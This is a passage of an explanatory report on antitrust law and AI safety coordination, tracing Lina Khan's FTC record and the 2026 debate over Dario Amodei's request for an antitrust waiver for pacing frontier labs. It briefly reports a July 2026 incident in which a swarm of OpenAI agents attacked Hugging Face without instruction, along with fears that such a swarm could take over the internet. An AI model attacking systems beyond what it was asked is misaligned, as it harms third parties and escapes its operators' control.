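The FTC could use its consumer protection powers to restrain only one lab at a time. A pacing agreement would bind several at once, but its members would need some confidence that enforcers would tolerate it. Khan is not known to have said in office how she would judge such an agreement. She did comment on companies that offered a good cause in return for leniency, and the Commission made several formal decisions about cooperation between competitors.

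### Environmental and social promises

In December 2022 Khan wrote in The Wall Street Journal about companies that promise to pursue environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as cutting emissions, hoping to get a merger approved. According to MSPoweruser, she described the agency's job as "to prevent illegal mergers, not to make the world a better place". Heather (2023), who worked on antitrust for a large business lobby, quotes her as writing that companies whose merger would crush competition cannot escape by "swearing to use their power for whatever they view as the greater good".

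Republicans had been pressing Khan about ESG for months. At a Senate hearing in September 2022, Senator Tom Cotton asked whether large companies such as the investment manager BlackRock broke the laws against collusion by pursuing ESG goals. According to the Washington Examiner's *FTC Chairwoman Khan rejects corporate ESG concessions in antitrust enforcement*, Khan replied that companies had tried to claim an ESG exemption and the FTC had told them "there is no such thing". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, testified beside her, and Hogan Lovells' *ESG initiatives* treats the two as agreeing that the antitrust laws contain no such exemption. In a letter of 5 December, which the Office of Rep. Fitzgerald (2022) published, House Republicans still worried that the FTC was asking merging companies about ESG and straying from the law. MLex's *Khan replies to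 Republican ESG inquiry* reports her reply that ESG policies can never make an illegal deal legal.

Khan's article therefore reassured conservatives who feared that a progressive chair would favour companies with progressive aims. Heather, who was not an ally of hers, called her position the traditional one.

The article is the closest Khan came in office to discussing a pacing agreement, but it is not very close, because it was about promises attached to mergers. If two coal companies merge and promise to plant trees, the trees do nothing to offset the companies' new power over the price of coal. If the same companies agree to burn less coal, the agreement that restricts competition also produces the benefit. A pacing agreement is like the second case. Cotton's question was closer to that case because it was about collusion, but Khan answered with a story about companies asking the agency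 for favours. She told a similar story to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. According to Legal Dive, the companies in that version admitted that their merger was a problem for competition and offered ESG commitments to get it through.

Khan was talking in these remarks about deals that were already illegal, so she didn't have to decide how to tell whether a deal is illegal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took on that harder question in its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements. The guidance let companies that cooperate against climate change count the benefits to all British consumers, including people who never buy their products. The FTC under Khan published no similar guidance.

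### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

Supreme Court precedent supported Khan's scepticism. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a professional society whose code of ethics barred its roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The Justice Department sued under Section 1. The society replied that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings and bridges less safe.

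The trial judge had made no finding on whether that was true, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to make one. Under the rule of reason, defendants may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court assumed that buyers who can choose among sellers will get better safety and quality as well as lower prices. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute" and told the engineers to take their argument to Congress.

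Supporters of a pacing agreement argue that a race makes labs careless, much as the engineers argued that bidding would make engineers careless. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one unnamed contributor wrote that the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, even a judge who accepted Khan's 15% estimate could not uphold an agreement merely because it reduced the danger.

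The Court's assumption is reasonable where the buyer bears most of the danger. A city that hires a cheap engineer may get a bad bridge, so it has a reason to check the engineer's work and pay more for better work. A company that buys access to a chatbot bears almost none of the risk of human extinction, so it has little reason to pay more to reduce it. The Court's economic argument is therefore much weaker for AI, although its legal rule makes no exception for risks to third parties. The Court was also considering a ban that covered every project, however simple.

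The Court accepted in that decision that professional rules can promote competition, and a shared safety test might do so. If several labs agree on how to measure whether a model can help design a weapon, publish their results and then decide separately about release, customers and governments can compare the models. If the labs also agree not to release any model until it passes, they have limited output, and the agreement is much harder to defend.

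Courts have reason to be wary even of safety standards, as *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) illustrates. A private fire-safety association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said they were worried about toxic fumes, but the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability for packing the meeting. Frontier labs that write a safety standard together could similarly choose tests that suit their own models and hinder open-weight ones.

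In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent more poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Court did not excuse the boycott, even though better pay might well have improved the defence those clients received.

### The carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Since the 1950s the companies had run what they presented as a joint effort against smog, sharing patents on pollution controls royalty-free. The government alleged that they had agreed not to compete, so that no company would advertise a cleaner car or install a new device before the others were ready. According to the complaint, the companies told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models.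 In 1964 the state approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then fitted controls to their 1966 models.

The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted the technical information they could exchange. No court decided whether the allegations were true, so the case is not a precedent like *Professional Engineers*, but it still gives enforcers good reason to distrust joint research with a worthy purpose. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over a similar agreement among German carmakers not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

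The comparison with AI fails because the carmakers allegedly delayed safety equipment while they kept selling cars, whereas labs in a pacing agreement would delay the product so that safety work could catch up. The closest match would be a secret agreement among labs not to test their models more thoroughly than a modest common standard requires. A public agreement could unintentionally have the same effect if labs treat the shared minimum as all they need to do.

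The case is also weak evidence that competition produces safety. Smog harms everyone in a city, so a driver who pays extra for a clean car gets almost none of the benefit. Competition alone therefore gave the carmakers little reason to clean up, and outside suppliers' devices became a threat to them only because of California's requirements. This fits the argument for regulating AI better than the argument for letting labs compete without regulation.

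Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that a joint delay hurt them. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a suit in which Michigan accused BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and a trade association of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. A federal judge dismissed it in 2026. He found most of the alleged harms too indirect and the claims about lost variety and innovation too thinly supported by law. The ruling concerned Michigan's right to sue and does not make such delays lawful. But someone who sued over a pacing agreement would have a similar difficulty, since it is hard to show what a year's delay in a model's release took from them.

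### Shared data and pricing algorithms

For almost thirty years, companies that wanted to share data with competitors used as guidance the policy statements that the FTC and the Justice Department wrote for hospitals and doctors in the 1990s. The agencies promised not to challenge surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, many companies and trade associations designed their data analysis around these conditions. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July. The agencies also withdrew a later statement on groups of providers that treat patients in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, according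 to McCarter & English, another law firm.

One reason was that algorithms can work out a competitor's strategy even from huge quantities of old, combined data, as Justice Department official Doha Mekki argued. That weakens the assumption behind the three-month rule. The conditions would not have helped frontier labs much anyway. The conditions covered surveys of prices and wages, and with so few frontier labs, it would be hard to hide one lab's results in an average of five.

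The agencies next applied this thinking to pricing algorithms. In March 2024 they filed a joint brief in a private suit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly used the same software to set room rates. The agencies argued that competitors can conspire through a shared algorithm without speaking to each other, and even if they sometimes depart from the prices it recommends. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived it on 29 July 2026. According to the firm, that decision and another appeals court's ruling from the previous year depended on whether the software pools competitors' confidential information, and the claim fails if each hotel's data stay separate.

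These cases matter to AI labs because a joint safety body could play the same role as the software. If four labs each sent it their planned release dates and it replied to each with a recommended date, a court could infer an agreement from what the labs sent and how they responded to the recommendations, even if they never spoke to each other. If the labs sent only descriptions of attacks on their models, the body would have no information it could use to coordinate their releases.

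This part of Khan's policy continued after the change of administration. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said in May 2026 that "software cannot launder collusion". Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that he later told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go.

On 23 July 2024 Khan, Kanter and the heads of the British and European Union competition authorities issued a joint statement on generative AI. They shared the FTC staff's concern that a few companies might control the main inputs or extend their power in digital markets to AI. They also worried that major companies might use partnerships with each other to steer the market for their own benefit, and warned that algorithms could help competitors share sensitive information or fix prices. To keep markets open, they favoured fair dealing, products that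 work together, and choice for customers.

Like the staff documents, the joint statement did not mention extinction or safety coordination. The officials promised to closely scrutinize any claim that making products work together would sacrifice privacy or security, repeating a point from Khan's Tech Summit speech six months earlier. They also wanted to act before harms to competition became "irreversible". The four heads signed the statement for their authorities, but the FTC's commissioners did not vote on it. It therefore has about the weight of a speech by Khan, though it also shows that her counterparts abroad agreed.

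### The withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines

The strongest evidence that the FTC distrusted agreements between competitors dates from 11 December 2024, when it and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had been in force since April 2000. According to the FTC, the Commission voted 3–2, with Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya in favour and Ferguson and Holyoak against. The agencies did not replace the guidelines.

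The guidelines explained how the agencies would judge joint ventures, shared research and similar projects. They contained two "safety zones". Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* describes the first, under which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone if it and its members together held no more than 20% of each market it might affect. The second covered some joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do similar work. Neither zone protected price fixing or other agreements that are illegal *per se*.

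A pacing agreement would not have fitted either zone. If five labs split a market equally, any two have 40% of it, twice the 20% limit. The research zone required strong competitors outside the agreement, but an agreement that leaves out several strong labs will not slow AI development much. A small joint project, such as one on detecting when models deceive their users, could have qualified, so this was the kind of cooperation that lost its written assurance.

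The Justice Department and FTC gave their reasons for withdrawing the guidelines in a one-page text, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*. They said that courts had decided important cases since 2000, and that the guidelines relied on older policy statements no longer in force and did not address AI, algorithmic pricing or other recent developments. They also said the guidelines risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes", and that companies should read the statutes and the cases instead.

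Some of these reasons are better than others. Guidelines from 2000 could hardly deal with generative AI. But the complaint about old policy statements is partly circular, because the agencies had withdrawn the health-care statements and replaced the merger guidelines in 2023. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects that the safety zones never gave immunity and only told companies which projects the agencies did not expect to challenge. According to the guidelines, as quoted by Mondaq, the zones covered cases where "anticompetitive effects are so unlikely that the Agencies presume the arrangements to be lawful".

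Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, defended the withdrawal most openly. He argued that the FTC fails in its duty if it leaves businesses to rely on flawed guidance, and wrote that collaborations among competitors "carry significant risks of anticompetitive conduct". Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, replied that businesses were now "grasping in the dark". She wrote that not every business has "antitrust lawyers on speed dial", and that the FTC would not need to publish any guidance if statutes and cases were enough.

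Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to the timing of the change, 40 days before a new president took office. He accepted that the Commission should review its guidance from time to time and did not defend the old text. The vote therefore shows only that the two Republicans did not want Khan's outgoing majority to change the policy, not that they trusted cooperation between competitors more than the majority did.

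Lawyers disagreed about how much the withdrawal mattered. Winston & Strawn's *Another Day, Another Withdrawal* (2024) called it "business as usual" for the two agencies and pointed out that the outgoing administration had no time left even to propose a replacement. Steptoe thought losing the safety zones would have little real effect. The underlying law did not change, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act stayed in place. Under that Act, courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government of their project face lower damages if they lose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this only partial protection for labs that want to slow down together.

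### Cooperation the agency accepted

In a footnote to the withdrawal, the agencies stood by an April 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. They repeated its conclusion that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". They reasoned that such sharing has a valuable purpose and that the information is very technical.

The 2014 statement covers information such as the digital signatures of malware, signs that a hacker has entered a network, and ways to stop an attack. According to Mondaq, this information differs from competitively sensitive facts about prices, output, customers, costs and business plans. A bank that tells its competitors how a hacker broke in does not help them raise their fees. The agencies still applied the rule of reason, so they were describing what the law already allowed. Congress went further the next year by exempting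 such exchanges from the antitrust laws.

Labs can easily apply the same reasoning to stolen passwords or to a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Other safety information is harder to classify. Suppose one lab warns another that its own next model can help design a dangerous virus. The warning might lead the second lab to check its model, but it also reveals what a competitor's unreleased product can do. The 2014 statement does not cover discussions of when to release either model. This limit became important when people cited the statement in the dispute over the antitrust waiver.

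The Khan FTC was more generous to workers. In an enforcement policy statement of 14 January 2025, the three Democrats broadly interpreted the exemption that lets workers organise, bargain and strike together. Without it, a strike could count as an agreement among competing sellers of labour. They thought it could protect people whom companies classify as independent contractors, such as many ride-hailing drivers. Ferguson (2025) dissented, again over the timing. He called it senseless for the outgoing Commission to announce future plans because "it has no future".

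The majority was interpreting an exemption that Congress had written, and Mondaq stresses that an agency cannot create a new one by policy statement. The workers concerned also have little power against the companies that hire them, whereas frontier labs already hold most of the power in their market. Khan's school of antitrust has long treated agreements among the weak and the powerful differently, so the labour statement is weak evidence of how her FTC would have treated a pacing agreement. Engineers at several labs who jointly refused to work on a dangerous model might have had a better claim to the exemption than their employers, but only if the dispute concerned their own working conditions.

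### The labs' joint safety bodies

By then the labs had been cooperating on safety for well over a year. On 21 July 2023, a week after the FTC withdrew the health-care statements, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test models before release and to share information about risks with each other and governments. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices.

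Neither Khan nor the Commission is known to have commented publicly on how antitrust law applied to the commitments or the Forum. In its study of AI partnerships, the FTC covered all four of the Forum's founders but did not ask about joint safety work. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden encouraged the FTC to keep AI markets competitive but did not tell it how to treat cooperation on safety.

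The labs could not safely take the FTC's silence as permission. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940, in a case against oil companies, that encouragement from government officials does not make a price-fixing scheme lawful unless Congress has authorised it. The FTC may also have seen nothing to object to, since the companies made their White House promises to the government and nothing in them fixed prices or release dates. It would then have had little reason to comment, particularly if a statement might encourage bolder projects.

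### The search for new guidelines

On 23 February 2026 the FTC, by then under Ferguson, and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidelines should contain. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), the agencies wanted to promote certainty and build on the 2000 text. Ferguson accused Khan's majority of acting "entirely out of spite and resentment" in withdrawing that text, a much harsher charge than he had made in his dissent. The agencies had published substantive reasons at the time, so the charge is at best an exaggeration. But the text had been in use for 24 years, and withdrawing it five weeks before a change of government, without a replacement, looks hurried.

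In the FTC announcement, the agencies asked about joint licensing, pricing algorithms, data sharing and cooperation over labour. They did not ask about AI safety, but some respondents raised it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wrote specifically to request guidance on AI safety and security. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter AI Central, ICLE proposed a safety zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. That is looser than the general limit set in 2000, but would probably still exclude an agreement among the leading labs.

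The agencies were still working on the new guidelines on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the guidelines should cover. Omeed Assefi, who had announced the inquiry for the Justice Department, had left at the end of June. The agencies had published no new guidelines by late November 2026, so when the labs asked for an antitrust waiver that September, they could rely on the 2014 cybersecurity statement but had no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

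## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver and the answers to it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for government help so that competing frontier labs could coordinate on slowing down. Khan is not known to have faced such a request as chair, although Anthropic had made a milder one to regulators in 2023, when it asked for guidance on which joint safety work the antitrust laws permit.

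### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. Two things had changed his mind. AI was advancing faster because labs were using it to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet.

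By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make their models safe, and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require the same of other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
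3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Embedded evaluators raise little antitrust difficulty, because a lab can admit them without making any agreement with its competitors. Joint limits on progress are more difficult. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Holland & Knight quote a footnote suggesting "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he also wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

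It is unclear how narrow the waiver would be. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads Amodei as asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Holland & Knight, such limits might require any model that can break into software at a certain success rate to pass specified safety checks before labs develop it further or release it. Labs might also agree to cap the computing power used in training or restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

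A waiver that covered only conversations would leave the labs at risk of antitrust liability as soon as they promised each other anything, or slowed down in a way that looked like a promise. Extending the waiver to any limits they agreed on would solve this problem, but it would also let the largest companies in the industry restrict their output together.

Amodei also wanted government regulation. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes him as calling regulation of all US frontier labs "the most effective method of pacing". But passing laws takes time, and according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wanted the companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

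### Khan's posts of 13 September

Khan responded on social media the next day. She was teaching law at Columbia and chairing New York City's Economic Development Corporation, and no longer spoke for any federal agency. According to The Tribune, she wrote that enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for "creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She added that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from the fact that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", a phrase she had used in 2023.

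Khan's claim about executives has some support from her time in office. In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, over poor data security. The order also bound Drizly's chief executive personally, even if he moved to another company, but it required him to protect data better and did not punish him for a crime. Khan said some state attorneys general were exploring whether AI companies and executives could be criminally liable when their models were involved in crimes.

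She also said that an AI company could be using an unfair method of competition if it exploits its customers' sensitive business information, for instance by tracking which tools they use. Her staff had made a similar point in January 2024 about companies that sell access to their models. She wanted state and federal enforcers to examine the industry's partnerships and cross-investments as well.

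In Khan's example, reported by Common Dreams, OpenAI could be liable to Hugging Face for the July attack, but the chipmaker Nvidia had just agreed to buy Hugging Face. Khan thought a lawsuit was now unlikely because Nvidia had a "strong incentive to see OpenAI continue full speed ahead". In a 2025 report on AI partnerships, which Khan reposted, the FTC's staff had worried that such ties would keep newcomers out. She now argued that these ties could also protect a company from the consequences of an accident. Her prediction about Nvidia was a reasonable guess, because OpenAI's growth creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Public enforcers could still sue, regardless of what Hugging Face decided.

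### Her October article and the call for new law

At the start of October, Khan rejected the waiver directly in an article for The New York Times. A few days earlier, President Trump had promised "tremendous self-regulation" while with AI executives at the White House. Khan compared this promise with Meta's efforts to oversee itself from about 2018, which she thought were meant to keep the government away. She wrote that jury trials later showed the company had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

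Much of the article repeated what she had said in office about existing laws and concentrated power. She also cited laws the FTC does not enforce, such as product liability and negligence, and noted that judges had already let several suits against AI companies go ahead.

Then she wrote that "Congress will need to legislate". In office she had asked Congress for little beyond restoring the FTC's power to recover money for consumers, though she had wondered aloud whether antitrust law would be enough. In 2026 she named three measures for lawmakers to consider:

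- mandatory testing of advanced AI systems
- breaking up the AI giants, where one company controls a critical technology, its inputs and its distribution
- "truly independent" supervision to monitor risk.

The break-ups follow from Khan's old concern about cloud providers that also sell their own models. Mandatory testing is the larger change, because it would let the government look for dangers before anyone is hurt. The FTC's ban on unfair practices is poorly suited to that, as the dispute over the word "likely" showed. Khan did not explain why she now wanted more law. She may have changed her mind after the July attack, or she may have felt freer to admit gaps because she was no longer suing companies that could quote her.

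Khan was unfair to Amodei in one respect. She wrote that he had proposed letting AI companies "police themselves", with the government's role limited to granting an exemption and persuading China to slow down too, a description that fits Trump's promise much better. Amodei had asked governments to require embedded evaluators and had called regulation the most effective way to set the pace.

She did not say whether labs may share what they know about attacks, or whether she would accept a slowdown ordered by Congress. Mandatory tests could themselves delay a model by months. She objects to competitors setting the pace among themselves, which does not rule out the government setting it. The article does not estimate the danger or mention her 15% estimate.

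### Kanter, Ferguson and Woodward

Jonathan Kanter, Khan's former counterpart at the Justice Department, also saw no need for an exemption. According to Mondaq, he told The Verge's podcast Decoder that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that the antitrust laws did not prohibit "legitimate collaboration" on safety and security.

Kanter's first point is true of a lab that wants to fix its own product, but it does not address Amodei's worry that a lab that waits will lose to one that doesn't. Kanter's second point depends on what counts as "legitimate". Sharing a list of known attacks clearly does, but agreeing on a release date may not.

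Ferguson, Khan's successor as chair, said at Georgetown University on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express. He argued that they were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. Mondaq quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". He presented this as his personal opinion and said that Trump would set the government's AI policy, so his remarks have about as much authority as Khan's interviews did when she was chair.

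Khan and Ferguson both opposed an exemption, but for different reasons. Khan wanted regulation and feared that an exemption would replace it. Ferguson distrusted both the exemption and the regulation, and he might call the mandatory testing that Khan favours a barrier to entry.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division as associate attorney general, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could allow coordination on safety, alluded to the 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq reported that the department was considering updated guidance.

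A meeting gives a company no legal protection, and the labs had reason to want something in writing. Five months earlier, Omeed Assefi, then the division's acting head, had warned AI companies against "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Such warnings may lead companies to avoid even lawful cooperation. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that labs want to work together to prevent a catastrophe but fear liability, and that policymakers already have the tools to reassure them. If Felstead is right, official guidance could be useful even though Kanter is right that much of this work is legal.

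### OpenAI, Cohere and the charge of moat-digging

On the day Ferguson spoke, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, sided with the sceptics in saying that the labs did not need a waiver to talk. He said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and cited airlines as an industry in which companies help each other with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

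His claim is compatible with Amodei's. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reported that, as far as outsiders could tell, the talks concerned cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to sound confident, because saying it needed a waiver would have cast doubt on weeks of meetings already held.

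The Information had reported that the three companies were also planning a joint standards body. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not be allowed to write the rules for such an important technology.

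Economists call one version of this complaint *raising rivals' costs*. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies it to the embedded evaluators. It argues that Anthropic bears the burden alone while it is the only company to admit them, but that if the state makes every company admit them, Anthropic gains an advantage over those for which the burden is heavier. The article casts Amodei as both parties in the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support it because it brings them customers.

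The American Conservative adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up could not afford that, and an evaluator with so much to lose may hesitate to criticise the lab that pays it. But how much a legal requirement would hurt newcomers depends on whom it covers. Amodei proposed rules for frontier companies. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, would apply full licensing only to companies above very large thresholds for revenue and spending on AI. Cohere might never reach those thresholds, but it would still have reason to object if three larger competitors wrote the tests.

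### What the labs could do, and under which law

The table orders four kinds of safety coordination by legal risk.

| Joint activity | Legal risk | Best available route | Main limit of that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities and attacks | Low | The 2014 cybersecurity statement | Does not cover release dates or business plans |
| Joint testing | Low to moderate | The National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Does not protect promises to restrict a member's other research |
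| Common release standards | Moderate to high | Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Pacing agreement | High | Act of Congress | Takes time, and courts would read the exemption narrowly |

For the first kind, Mondaq lists model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as closely related to the cyber threat data that the 2014 statement covers. Congress has separately exempted the exchange of such data, but that exemption lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it.

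Joint testing fits the research Act fairly well. If labs set up a shared project to measure whether models can help design weapons, and notify the government within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit against them can recover only actual losses. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict what members may research elsewhere, so it would not protect a promise among labs to stop training models.

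Standard-setting is harder to protect. In 2004 Congress extended some of the Act's protection to standards organisations, but only to those that are open to affected parties and balance their interests. The protection does not cover the companies that take part. A body run by three frontier labs would probably not qualify, and even if it did, the labs themselves would not be protected.

The labs could instead describe their planned standard to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to sue, though it can change its mind later. The department can also work quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In July 2020 the department told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of information about their capacity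 to make antibody treatments. But those companies were trying to increase and speed up production, and a release standard may reduce or delay the supply of products.

An FTC advisory opinion works similarly. The Commission can withdraw one, but it will not normally proceed against a company that relied on the opinion in good faith and disclosed all the relevant facts. To get one from the Commission itself, the labs would need the support of Ferguson, who has already expressed his suspicion.

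Neither document would help much with a pacing agreement, because enforcers are unlikely to approve something that a court may condemn without hearing the reasons for it. Lawfare cites Anthropic's advice that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those details make it harder for members to cheat, but they also make the pause look like a cartel, since competitors would have a written schedule for withholding their products and someone to enforce it. Holland & Knight suggest that labs promise to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. That would be legally safer, but it gives up the joint limit that Amodei wanted.

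The executive branch does have one power that resembles a waiver. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, it can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow them get a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. It is doubtful that the power could cover an agreement to build less, because officials have mostly used it to increase supply.

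Private lawsuits limit the protection offered by every route except a statutory exemption or defence. A winning plaintiff normally recovers three times its loss. If labs delayed a cheaper model by six months and their customers spent an extra $2 billion as a result, the customers could claim $6 billion, and each lab could be liable for the whole amount. The customers would have trouble proving what the delay cost them, but a company's lawyers may not want to risk $6 billion on that difficulty. Official guidance might persuade a judge, as Mondaq notes, but it would not prevent customers from suing.

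### Proposals in Congress

Labs can lobby together for an antitrust exemption because the Supreme Court has protected joint requests to the government from antitrust liability since 1961. By September 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill.

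Their proposal matches the "safety conversations" in Amodei's request quite closely. It would help a lab warn competitors about a dangerous behaviour in a new model, a case on which the 2014 statement is unclear. But an exemption for sharing information about threats would not naturally cover a promise to delay the next model.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described his second step differently, as democratic governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI", and now outlined a statute. Under it, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could also block training or deployment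 if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

If Congress imposed these limits, the labs would not need to agree on them, so Section 1 would not block them. The proposal also brought Amodei closer to Khan's position, since both now wanted mandatory testing and outside supervision. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He also wrote that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from liability for harm. None of his five principles involved breaking up an AI company.

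Meanwhile, Anthropic acted alone, which requires no waiver. According to InfoCom, it postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors. That is at most a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, which suggests he thinks a lab can wait much longer when its competitors must do the same. Thezvi found that evaluators had less access than the labs had promised, partly because the labs had trade secrets to protect.

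## Whether fear of catastrophe and distrust of coordination are compatible

Someone can put the chance of extinction at 15% and oppose a pacing agreement without contradicting herself if she thinks the agreement would fail or that there is a better way to get the same protection. It is harder to say whether she would be right, and Khan never answered that question in one place.

Khan's record suggests four arguments for holding both views: catastrophe is a matter for Congress and other agencies, concentration is itself a danger, upstream companies should answer for harm they could have prevented, and public authorities should set any limits on development. She made the second and third arguments in office, although she was talking about hacking and scams. The first and fourth are mostly reconstructions from a podcast remark and from what she wrote in 2026, after she had left the agency.

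### Leaving catastrophe to Congress

Khan said on Hard Fork that she was glad it was not her job to think about extinction, but she did not say whose job it was. A defender could say that an antitrust enforcer applies the competition laws, while Congress and agencies that understand weapons and computer security deal with catastrophe. Khan's statement in October 2026 that Congress would need to legislate fits this division of labour, but by then she had been out of office for twenty months.

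The division makes sense. FTC lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether an unreleased model could take over a network. If officials could set aside any law that seemed to hinder efforts to prevent a disaster, companies would seek exemptions from whichever official was most frightened. Courts have also already said, since *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), that arguments that competition is dangerous belong before Congress.

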